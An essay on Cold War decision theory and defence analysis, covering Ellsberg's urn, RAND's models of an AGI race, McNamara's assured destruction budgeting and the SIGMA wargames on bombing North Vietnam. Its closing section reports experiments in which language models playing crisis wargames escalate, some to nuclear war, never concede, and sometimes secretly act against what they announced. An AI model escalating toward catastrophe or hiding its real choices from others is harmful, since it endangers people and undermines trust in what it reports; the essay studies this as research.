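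The historian Sonja Amadae argues in *Prisoners of Reason* (2016) that the theory did affect policy. She says that treating nuclear rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma weakened the case for relying on mutual deterrence and helped justify plans for fighting and prevailing in a nuclear war, which President Jimmy Carter endorsed in a 1980 directive. This is compatible with Wilson's findings, since officials could have used prisoner's-dilemma reasoning in the 1970s even if Schelling's idea of stability came from elsewhere in 1958. It is harder to show that the reasoning changed their decisions. Military planners had wanted to target Soviet forces since the 1940s, and more accurate missiles made this easier, so much of the shift might have happened without the theory.

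### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's threshold assumes that a government puts a single probability on an attack and then maximizes expected utility. A year later, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he challenged that assumption with a thought experiment. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins.

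| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. Under expected utility, preferring A to B means thinking that black is less likely than red, so the probability of black is below 1/3. Preferring D to C means thinking that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, so the probability of black is above 1/3. No probability satisfies both. People seem to avoid bets whose odds they do not know.

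Ellsberg tried such choices informally on colleagues and leading decision theorists. Some who saw the contradiction still did not want to change their answers, including Leonard Savage, who wrote the axioms those answers violate. Later controlled experiments found the same pattern in many other people.

Ellsberg suggested that people combine their best estimate with the worst case, giving the worst case more weight when they have less confidence in the estimate. With equal weights, A is worth $33. B has a best estimate of $33 and a worst case of nothing, so it is worth about $17. C has a best estimate of $67 and a worst case of $33, so it is worth $50. D is worth $67. The rule therefore produces the usual choices of A over B and D over C.

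Giving extra weight to the worst case when the odds are unknown does little harm in a bet on an urn, but it can lead a government to start a nuclear war. Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking first at −30 and being attacked at −100, so that by expected utility it should strike only if the chance of an attack is above 30 per cent. It thinks the chance is probably 25 per cent but could be as high as 50. By expected utility, waiting is worth −25, so it waits. If it gives equal weight to its best estimate and the worst case, waiting is worth −37.5, halfway between −25 and −50, so it strikes.

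### RAND's games of the AI race

RAND has recently built similar models of a race between the United States and China to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons or a war between the two countries.

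Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of *c*.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, *c* = 10 | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate, *c* = 10 | 66 | 50 |
| Baseline, *c* = 30 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerate, *c* = 30 | 46 | 30 |

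When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if they both stayed at the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. When *c* is 30, each country prefers to stay at the baseline if it expects its rival to stay there, and prefers to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate, so both staying and both accelerating are equilibria.

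The second case is Schelling's problem again. A country that puts the chance of its rival accelerating above 1 − 16/30, or about 47 per cent, should accelerate too, even though both would prefer that neither did. Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for the two countries to share information and verify each other's restraint. Verification helps here because each country wants to show that it is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification would not be enough without some penalty for accelerating.

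Mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium in this model because the first country to accelerate is assumed to bring on the whole cost and the second to add nothing, so holding back against a racing rival makes nobody safer. If a second racer instead added another 20 to a *c* of 30, each country would get 10 when both accelerate, less than the 14 from holding back. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither country would race. Abraham and colleagues list the original assumption among the model's limitations. They also assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, that governments control the pace of their companies, and that both countries agree on the benefits and dangers.

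Their repeated version adds the payoffs that countries get from AI before AGI arrives. Suppose each country sticks to one pace, and *c* is 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the baseline is stable only if its payoff per round is at least 0.67 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the payoff has to be at least 6 higher. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer. A slower pace is also unlikely to have the higher payoff before AGI arrives, since faster developers would usually have better products to sell.

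Root (2026) starts *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium both countries sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control. Mazarr, also at RAND, takes a different approach in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the centre that produced the 2025 model, and proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

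Repetition can support cooperation in the 2025 model but makes competition worse in Root's. Choosing between the two models would require knowing what each government expects to gain from AGI, what it fears, and how it would respond to its rival. American strategists in 1958 also lacked this kind of knowledge about the Soviet Union.

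## Assured destruction and program budgeting in the Pentagon

Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1961 after running the Ford Motor Company, hired several people from RAND. Charles Hitch became comptroller and took charge of the Defense Department's budget, which was about half of the federal budget. He had spent years criticising other analysts' criteria and now had to help supply criteria for the department. Alain Enthoven, a younger RAND economist, worked in systems analysis and, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, held the new post of assistant secretary in that field from 1965 to 1969.

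### One task and four weapons

Until then, each service drew up its own budget one year at a time, under headings such as pay, construction and equipment. Anyone who wanted to know what the country spent on nuclear retaliation had to add the cost of the bombers in one budget to the cost of the missile submarines in another. Program budgeting groups forces by mission, whichever service owns them, and projects their costs over several years.

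The Air Force's proposal for a new bomber shows why this mattered. In 1965 the Air Force asked for $11.8 million to start defining the aircraft. McNamara's draft memorandum to President Johnson that November, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), put the full cost of 200 bombers at $8.9 billion or more. A one-year budget would have shown only the $11.8 million, about a thousandth of the full cost.

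In his December 1964 Department of Defense memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara had already compared the bomber with three other ways of attacking about 150 Soviet cities. These cities contained a quarter of the Soviet population and two-thirds of the country's industry.

| Weapon | Service | Number needed | Five-year cost, existing Soviet defences | Five-year cost, improved Soviet forces |
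|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles in silos | Air Force | 540 | $2.6 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Polaris missiles in submarines | Navy | 640 | $4.0 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Existing B-52s with a new missile | Air Force | 160 | $1.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Proposed new bomber | Air Force | 100 | $6.0–7.2 billion | $16–18 billion |

The costs cover remaining research and purchases plus five years of operation. They exclude money already spent, which is why the B-52s look so cheap. The threats in the last column differ from row to row. Both kinds of missile face defences around 15 cities, and Minuteman also faces an attack by 300 Soviet missiles, while the bombers face better defences against bombers. Because these are separate bad cases, the ranking of the first three weapons depends on which case one fears most. But the new bomber was the most expensive in both columns by a wide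 margin, and McNamara refused to start full development.

This was suboptimization. It worked well for choosing between weapons but did not establish how many cities the United States needed to be able to destroy.

### A curve that flattens

At first, McNamara preferred to aim at Soviet forces and spare cities, at least early in a war, as he proposed in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. But under that policy, every new Soviet missile gave the Air Force a reason to ask for more of its own. William Kaufmann came from RAND in 1961 and, according to *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), wrote speeches and memoranda for seven defense secretaries. He recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) that Strategic Air Command asked for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles and that McNamara kept asking what the ceiling was.

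Assured destruction meant being able to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a well-planned surprise attack on American forces. This goal put a ceiling on the number of warheads needed. An attacker who wants to do the most damage starts with the largest cities, so each additional warhead tends to do less damage than the one before. The first three columns of this table come from the 1964 memorandum, which assumed one-megaton warheads and little protection from fallout. The last two columns give the percentage points gained per 100 warheads added since the row above.

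| Warheads delivered | Population killed (%) | Industry destroyed (%) | Population gain per 100 warheads | Industry gain per 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 50 | 11 | 50 |
| 200 | 19 | 65 | 8 | 15 |
| 400 | 28 | 74 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 39 | 77 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 45 | 79 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 49 | 80 | 1 | 0.25 |

Beyond about 850 warheads, the remaining targets were towns of fewer than 20,000 people. McNamara judged that killing 55 million people, about a quarter of the population, and destroying more than two-thirds of industry would be "intolerable punishment". By interpolation, fewer than 300 warheads would cause this much damage. In his 1965 memorandum, he based the costing on 400.

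The curve for industry bends sharply, and going from 400 warheads to 800 destroys only another 3 per cent of industry. The curve for population does not bend this way. Deaths at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 warheads are 25, 46, 68, 94 and 118 million, so each doubling adds between 21 and 26 million. The curve flattens steadily but has no particular point at which to stop. McNamara reasonably judged that killing another 26 million people would add nothing useful to deterrence, but he could not have read that off the graph.

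### From warheads to missiles

The table counts only warheads that explode over their targets. To work out how many to buy, a planner has to allow for losses at each stage Wohlstetter listed, such as surviving the enemy's attack and getting through the defences. If 40 per cent of the force arrives, delivering 400 warheads requires buying 1,000. If half as many survive the enemy's attack, it requires buying 2,000. A service that wanted more missiles could no longer point to new Soviet targets, but it could still argue for more pessimistic assumptions about losses.

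In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), Kermit Gordon, the government's budget director, used McNamara's own figures to argue for buying Minuteman missiles more slowly. The standard for assured destruction at that time was 30 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry. The table gives the expected damage in 1969 from the whole American force, including submarines and bombers.

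| Minuteman missiles | Population killed, industry destroyed: expected conditions | Population killed, industry destroyed: pessimistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 57% | 17%, 30% |
| 950 | 69%, 82% | 29%, 50% |
| 1,200 | 71%, 89% | 32%, 53% |

Under expected conditions, the United States could meet the standard without any Minuteman missiles. Under pessimistic conditions, 950 almost met it, and the 1,200 that McNamara wanted slightly exceeded it.

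An official critique from the same year, since published by the State Department, examined how likely the pessimistic conditions were. They combined six misfortunes, such as better Soviet defences and less reliable American missiles. Even if each had a 50 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of all six was 1 in 64, or less than 2 per cent. That calculation understates the risk because it treats the six as independent, and a Soviet government making a great effort might surprise the Americans in several ways at once. Still, it was right to ask how likely the conditions were before spending about a billion dollars on the extra 250 missiles.

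The critique also compared three years of plans. McNamara's department justified its missiles in 1961 by the need to attack Soviet forces, in 1962 mainly by the need to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 by assured destruction. The plans called for 1,987, 2,163 and 1,972 missiles respectively. If these arguments had determined the totals, the totals should have changed more. A covering note suggested that McNamara might have judged them to be the fewest the services would accept, and predicted that Enthoven would respond to criticism by changing the rationale but not the figures.

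McNamara eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1964 he estimated that the planned missile force could still kill 105 million people after a Soviet first strike, nearly twice as many as he thought deterrence required. Assured destruction helped him refuse further missiles, but there is little sign that he used it to work out how many to have.

### A budget rule, a theory of deterrence or a war plan

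As a budget rule, assured destruction needed only a rough number, high enough to be safe and definite enough to end an argument. Kaufmann called it "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily", and also a "white lie". Setting the number somewhat too high would waste money but leave the country no less safe from attack.

McNamara needed evidence about Soviet leaders to show that the assured destruction standard would deter them, and he had very little. He wrote in 1964 that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was enough. The share of the Soviet population that US forces had to be able to kill fell from 30 per cent to about 25, and later to between 20 and 25, though nobody had learned anything new about what Soviet leaders feared. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that political leaders would regard the loss of even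 one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophe. If so, the standard was far too high. Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, thought Soviet leaders might care most about their armed forces and their political control. If Brown was right, the percentage of the population killed was the wrong quantity to measure.

Another problem was that the damage estimates depended on how analysts measured industry. In 1965 they stopped giving extra weight to war industries, which were concentrated in a few places, and the estimated damage fell even though no factory had moved. This is tolerable in a budget rule, since officials can adjust the required percentage to match. It is a problem if the percentage is supposed to describe what deters Soviet leaders, because revising a Pentagon index would presumably not make them harder to deter.

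Some people nevertheless treated the figures as knowledge about deterrence. A paper from Brookings (2012) criticizes the formula for giving an answer with "apparent mathematical precision" and for influencing official assessments well into the 1980s. People could make the same mistake with an AI safety test if a company chose the pass mark to decide when to stop testing and others took a pass as proof that the model was safe.

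The war plans always differed from the assured destruction standard. McNamara wrote in the 1964 memorandum that if deterrence failed, the United States should aim its forces to reduce damage to itself by attacking Soviet weapons before they could take off. He considered using everything against cities a poor use of the force. The plans were also much larger than the standard. According to Bunk's *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*, the 1960 plan called for 3,423 weapons to hit 1,043 targets in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. Their total yield was 7,847 megatons, nearly twenty times the 400 megatons that McNamara's department later used for costing.

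General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, insisted that "We never targeted cities." This is hard to accept without qualification, because planners could aim at military targets and still destroy the cities around them. *335 Million Dead* (2019) describes a pre-emptive strike under an early version of the plan, using only the forces on alert. Its main targets were nuclear forces and command posts, but it would have struck 199 Soviet cities with populations of at least 50,000. Casualties would have reached 37 per cent of the Soviet population, a higher percentage than in McNamara's standard, although his figure counted only deaths.

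The confusion between the standard and the plan has lasted. In 1969 Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute added the word "mutual" to assured destruction to get the acronym MAD. Trachtenberg (2023) complains that commentators still describe American strategy as a plan to strike cities. In 1970 President Nixon asked Congress whether a president should have no option in a nuclear attack but to order the mass destruction of enemy civilians. His complaint was fair, because the war plans offered no small options. But changing the percentages in McNamara's memoranda would not have added any. That required rewriting the plans, and officials did not adopt new guidance for doing so until 1974.

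### Cutting requests and missing what was hard to count

For the five years from mid-1966, the services asked for $50.5 billion for strategic forces, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. The method accounts for some of the cut, though any secretary would have cut something. About half the difference was a $12.7 billion missile defence system that the Army wanted to deploy. McNamara opposed large defences of this kind mainly because he thought the Soviet Union could offset them with more missiles, for less than the Americans would spend building them. This argument did not depend on assured destruction.

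The method's other advantage was that it exposed assumptions to people outside the department. Gordon did not need to be an expert on missiles to notice that the case for more of them depended on the pessimistic columns. The analysts also asked the services to study the same questions. The Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) examined how to limit damage from a Soviet attack. It used each service's estimates of what its own weapons could contribute to look for the mix with the lowest cost for a given number of survivors. It found that a 50 per cent error in some costs could drastically change the best split between two kinds of bomber defence, but that the total cost of the best mix changed by less than 20 per cent, so an official who knew this could worry less about the split.

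Officers resented being overruled by young civilians, and American Heritage notes that the analysts' occasional lack of tact made matters worse. But the officers also had a good argument that the comparisons neglected anything hard to count. In 1964 McNamara saw some merit in bombers being flexible, reusable and able to make a show of force in a crisis, but said these qualities would not justify a bomber force by themselves. Within two years B-52s were dropping conventional bombs in Vietnam. McNamara then wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that strategic bombers might have to support conventional operations on a much wider scale. He may still have been right to refuse the new bomber, since the B-52s could do this work. But a comparison based only on the cost of destroying cities left out conventional bombing, which soon turned out to matter.

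### Wildavsky's critique

In August 1965 President Johnson ordered most of the civilian government to adopt program budgeting. Departments had to define their objectives, group spending by objective, estimate costs and results several years ahead, and compare alternatives.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, became the best-known critic of this decision. In *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966), he argued that a budget settles whose preferences prevail, through bargaining that a search for efficiency cannot replace. An analyst who ignores a policy's political costs leaves out something that officials must consider when choosing it. Wildavsky also expected the system to shift power towards the top of each department, where the analysts worked.

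In his second article, *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), Wildavsky argued that the Pentagon was a bad model for civilian departments adopting the planning, programming and budgeting system (PPBS). Pentagon analysts could draw on more than a decade of work at RAND, and their secretary wanted analysis and used it. Most civilian departments had few trained analysts, poor data and no accepted theory connecting what they spent with what they achieved. He concluded that nobody knew how to do program budgeting in these conditions. Staff produced large quantities of paper to satisfy the requirement, and senior officials mostly ignored it.

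Even choosing the budget headings was difficult. School lunches feed children, may help them learn, and provide a market for farmers. Putting the whole cost under nutrition makes the lunches look like an expensive way to feed children, while dividing it among the three objectives requires arbitrary percentages. The Pentagon had the same problem with the B-52, which had both nuclear and conventional roles, but most of the Pentagon's nuclear weapons had one main purpose.

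Wildavsky favoured analysis, but he wanted small teams to study a few important policies in depth and leave the rest of the budget alone. The experience of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare partly supports his view. In 1966 its analysts compared several health programmes by the cost of preventing a death, and found that persuading people to wear seat belts was much cheaper than screening for cancer. They did not need to reorganise the department's whole budget to do this. However, their criterion gave no weight to diseases such as arthritis that disable many people but kill few.

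RAND's own analysts saw the danger of copying the Pentagon too quickly. Quade and Boucher (1968) wrote in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* that anyone taking systems analysis into other fields had to understand how and why it had worked in defence. By then, the civilian departments had been filling in program budgeting forms for more than two years. The Nixon administration dropped that requirement in 1971, but the Pentagon kept its own system for decades.

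## Political wargames and the bombing of North Vietnam

McNamara's analysts could estimate what 400 warheads would do to Soviet industry, but they could not use a damage curve to predict how the government in Hanoi would respond to bombing, which was the hard question in Vietnam. RAND had developed another method for such questions, the political wargame, in which people play the governments in an imaginary crisis. In 1964 American officials played two games about bombing North Vietnam, and the bombing failed in both. The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965.

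### RAND's two Cold War Games

RAND's mathematicians, including Olaf Helmer and Alexander Mood, built the first version of the game in 1954. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes it from RAND's archives. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage each other and go to war. The rules set the losses from a hydrogen bomb in advance. One kind of attack destroyed half of a country's capital and 30 per cent of both its population and its forces.

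Helmer wanted political experts to help write the rules but not to use their intuition during play. He compared a player to an "analogue computer", which receives stimuli and produces decisions. If the players reacted enough like real governments, a planner could predict a strategy's consequences by playing it in the game.

The game never got that far. In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by dropping hydrogen bombs on each other, and the player running an invented Middle East then occupied both. The final round ended in atomic war after about two years of game time. When RAND's social scientists complained that the politics was unrealistic, Helmer replied that he had not been aiming for realism, at least in detail. That is a fair defence of a prototype, but a game meant to predict how governments react needs realistic politics.

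Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, of RAND's Social Science Division, designed a rival game with several colleagues and gave it the same name. Teams of specialists played the American, Soviet and West European governments, and could do anything those governments had the power to do. A team submitted each move in writing, with a date, and the referees could ask why it chose the move and what it expected to happen next. The referees then decided whether the move was plausible and how much the other teams would find out about it. They could leak a secret move in part or pass on a false version. Another group played "Nature", which supplied events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of leaders. The referees could also return to an earlier point and let the teams try something else.

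RAND played this game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round lasted a month and took up nearly all the working time of 13 people, including three State Department diplomats.

Nobody kept score. Joseph Goldsen, who was on the American team, explained that governments value gains and losses on different scales and over different lengths of time. Some victories also turn out to be disasters, so players may not know what a result is worth even when the game is over. To keep score, the designers would have had to invent payoffs for whole countries, the difficulty Helmer had raised with Kenneth Arrow in 1948. They also thought that the mathematicians' game still depended on judgement, which the mathematicians had moved into the rules, where the players could not question it.

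In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) proposed that games could educate the players, test a strategy before it was tried in practice, and reveal problems for further research. The educational claim has the best support. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, reported that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious when they played as the governments they had criticised. The claim about testing strategies is much weaker, because a strategy's success in a game depended on what the other players and the referees believed.

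No team used nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds. Emery thinks the game's realism made the players feel responsible for the consequences. That may be right, but the two games also differed in their players, rules and level of secrecy. The Soviet and European teams also had instructions to do what they thought their governments would do, so their restraint may show only that they expected those governments to be restrained.

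The format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the political scientist Reid Pauly has studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in two of them. The Pentagon's games on Vietnam also had teams, free moves and referees.

### Coercion by graduated pain

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from hurting an enemy until it gives the thing up. An army can capture a town without the enemy's consent, but bombing meant to hurt works only if the enemy decides to comply. The attacker therefore has to threaten further pain and convince the enemy that the pain will stop if it gives in. Schelling thought that making an enemy act, which he called compellence, is usually harder than deterring it, because an enemy has to give way in public but can be deterred without anyone noticing.

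Suppose, for illustration, that a government values winning a war at 100 and giving up at 0, and thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it fights on. Fighting on is then worth 60 minus the damage the government still expects to suffer. Past damage does not count, because giving up will not undo it.

Suppose also that enemy bombers can destroy assets worth 80. If the government is sure that they will destroy everything unless it gives up, fighting on is worth −20 and it should give up. But if the bombers destroy assets worth 50 on the first day, they have only 30 left to threaten. Fighting on is now worth 30, so the government should continue. The argument for graduated pain is therefore that the attacker should start with small raids, show that worse will follow, and leave most of the targets intact so that it can still threaten them.

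The theory predicts that an enemy will give way while it still has a lot to lose. The longer it holds out, the less likely it is to give way, because each week of bombing leaves less to threaten and gives it time to adapt. The threat can also fail from the start. A government that values winning at 200 values fighting on at 120 before damage, so a threat of 80 will not make it give way. The same threat will also fail against the original government if it thinks there is an even chance that the bombers will go home before doing any harm, because it then expects damage of 40 and values fighting on at 20.

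The outcome therefore depended on how much Hanoi wanted to win, how likely it thought victory was, and how long it expected the Americans to persist, none of which anyone in Washington could measure.

### SIGMA I and SIGMA II

The Joint War Games Agency ran political games for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. Its SIGMA series on Southeast Asia ran from 1962 to 1967, according to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024). After the first game, the communist team said it had been trying to win, even if that took years, while the American team seemed to be trying not to lose.

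SIGMA I-64 took place from 6 to 9 April 1964. The catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists two moves and three teams of about 15 people, drawn from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. According to a Hoover Institution panel on the series, Blue represented the United States and South Vietnam, Red represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas in the South), and Yellow represented China. The scenario began that June with the capture of an American airman, which exposed the American role in the war. The teams then explored what would happen if the United States put growing military pressure on the North.

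The pressure did not work, partly because the Viet Cong needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day from the North, which six trucks carrying 2.5 tons each could deliver. Even if bombing destroyed 80 per cent of the trucks on the way, the North could get the same amount through by sending thirty.

The game's director wrote in 1964 that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" from the air and commando raids that South Vietnam could then carry out. Schneider and Ganz quote this as evidence that bombing was ineffective, but the director was referring to much weaker attacks than the United States could make. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, objected that bombing only had to discourage the North from supporting the guerrillas, not destroy its ability to do so. The next game partly tested this idea, which was close to Schelling's.

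SIGMA II-64 ran from 8 to 17 September 1964, a month after Congress authorised Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia. The Blue players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA); John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense; and General Curtis LeMay, who by then headed the Air Force. Henry Rowen, a co-author of RAND's bomber basing study, played North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh.

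The game began in an imagined April 1965. Blue called up reserves, sent an infantry division and an airborne brigade to South Vietnam, and bombed the North. By the end of the first day of play it had destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list. It then mined Haiphong harbour, attacked airfields and bridges, and wrecked the North's only machine-tool plant.

Red, the North Vietnamese team, avoided a direct fight. It shelled American airfields, publicised the damage from the bombing, tried to weaken the South Vietnamese government, and kept sending men south. The North's economy was mostly agricultural and its allies supplied the manufactured goods it needed, so the referees could reasonably let Red continue. According to Nautilus, Red countered every American move despite the deaths and the ruined infrastructure. When play ended, Blue was bombing targets in China, planning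 to land troops in North Vietnam, and divided over whether to use nuclear weapons.

### The games and Rolling Thunder

President Johnson began Operation Rolling Thunder, the sustained bombing of North Vietnam, on 2 March 1965. He hoped that gradually heavier attacks would break the North's morale and end its support for the guerrillas, according to *The Air Wars in Vietnam*, a 2025 chapter in a Cambridge history of the war. The campaign lasted until the end of October 1968.

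| | SIGMA games | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnam's response | Absorbs the bombing and sends more men south | Absorbed the bombing and sent more men south |
| American ground forces | Several divisions, with pressure for more | More than 500,000 troops by 1968 |
| American opinion | Protests and a political crisis | Large protests, and Johnson did not seek re-election |
| Pace of the bombing | Every listed target destroyed almost at once | Gradual, with pauses and many targets off limits |
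| China | American air strikes on China and a confrontation in Laos | Chinese engineers and anti-aircraft troops in the North, but no ground war with the Americans |

The games were right about the most important point, that the bombing would be largely ineffective. In 1966 a group of scientists working for the Pentagon concluded that it had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Clodfelter, who compares the three American air campaigns against North Vietnam in *Air Power and Limited War*, likewise judges that Rolling Thunder contributed little to Johnson's aims.

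LeMay thought that a sudden, overwhelming attack would have worked. SIGMA II is slight evidence against this, because Blue destroyed the listed targets quickly and the North still fought on, though the referees might have been wrong that it would. According to the Cambridge chapter, Johnson's restrictions caused part of the failure, but the kind of war mattered more. The guerrillas fought infrequently and needed few supplies, so bombers had little to cut off. In 1972 the North invaded with tanks and regular divisions, which needed far more fuel and ammunition, and American bombing hurt it much more.

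Schelling's theory can explain the result in hindsight. One could say that Hanoi valued victory at 200, or that it expected the Americans to give up first. But the theory could have explained a success just as easily, so it would have been useful in 1964 only if someone could have estimated Hanoi's values beforehand. The specialists who played North Vietnam did roughly that without using numbers.

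### How much Schelling influenced the bombing

The journalist Fred Kaplan argued in a 2005 article, carried by the History News Network, that Schelling played a "crucial role" in the strategies of controlled escalation and punitive bombing. The main link was McNaughton, Schelling's friend and one of McNamara's closest advisers, who helped plan the bombing. Officials often described the bombing in Schelling's terms, as a way of sending signals to Hanoi.

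Kaplan also provides the best evidence against a simple version of this claim. In 1964, McNaughton asked Schelling what the United States could demand that North Vietnam would obey, that Americans could soon verify, and that the North could not simply undo once the bombing stopped. They discussed it for more than an hour and found no good answer. Schelling did advise that if a bombing campaign had not succeeded within three weeks, it never would, but Johnson continued the bombing for more than three and a half years.

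Johnson also had his own reasons for bombing gradually. China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, and he did not want to provoke it again. He wanted to protect his domestic programme from a larger war, and his advisers believed that careful pressure had worked in the Cuban missile crisis. Schelling probably influenced how officials described and justified the campaign, but Kaplan's word "crucial" seems too strong, because Johnson would have had good reasons for a limited campaign without Schelling's work. Schelling's theory did make it easier to believe that one could work.

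### Why the games did not change the decision

Two players, McCone and Under-Secretary of State George Ball, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a recent game had shown them to be ineffective.

Others rejected the results. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and Bundy was also critical. McNamara thought they emphasized human emotions too much and rational calculations of damage too little. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results ever got past McNamara to Johnson. The timing was also bad. The Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* recounts that Johnson was putting off the main decisions until after the November election. By then, the second game was two months old.

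The games also gave officials no attractive alternative. Their results suggested that bombing would fail and that a ground war would be long and unpopular, which left withdrawal or a negotiated settlement that might amount to defeat. Officials unwilling to accept either could find plenty of faults in a game whose referees had decided so much of the result.

The critics were wrong about the war but had reason to question SIGMA II as evidence. North Vietnam withstood the bombing in the game because its players and the referees thought it would. The game worked out the consequences of that belief and made senior officials face them, but it did not provide independent evidence that the belief was true.

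Writers have also given the games too much credit. A Hoover Institution report says that they accurately predicted the dates on which America would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang. In SIGMA II, the president ordered Marines to Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and Johnson did approve sending them that day. But the staff had written that date into the opening scenario before play began. The play itself led to air strikes on China, which never happened in reality.

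A single correct forecast is weak evidence that a forecasting method is good. Suppose a good method is right about whether a bombing campaign will work 80 per cent of the time, and a useless one is right 50 per cent of the time. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that wargames are a good method should be about 62 per cent confident after one correct forecast, and about 91 per cent confident after five independent ones. The SIGMA games were not independent, though, because one agency ran them all and they drew on much the same expertise. They were also not always realistic. A 1966 game assumed from the start that a weakened North Vietnam had agreed to wind down the war.

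To validate the method, researchers would need a record of many forecasts, including failed ones, made before the outcomes were known. RAND's analysts did not think anyone had done this. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) discussed the complaint that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them. *Gaming* (Brewer, 1974) still listed validation among the subjects needing research.

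### Language models as players

Language models make wargames easy to repeat. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which eight copies of a model each controlled a country during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear war.

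In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident. The table shows how often each model reached at least the given level of escalation.

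| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions.

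Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also partly explain this, since every game produced a winner. RAND's players, who were not scored, never used nuclear weapons in their four rounds.

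Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, mostly because it became much more willing to escalate. However, each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of the scenarios may explain some of the difference.

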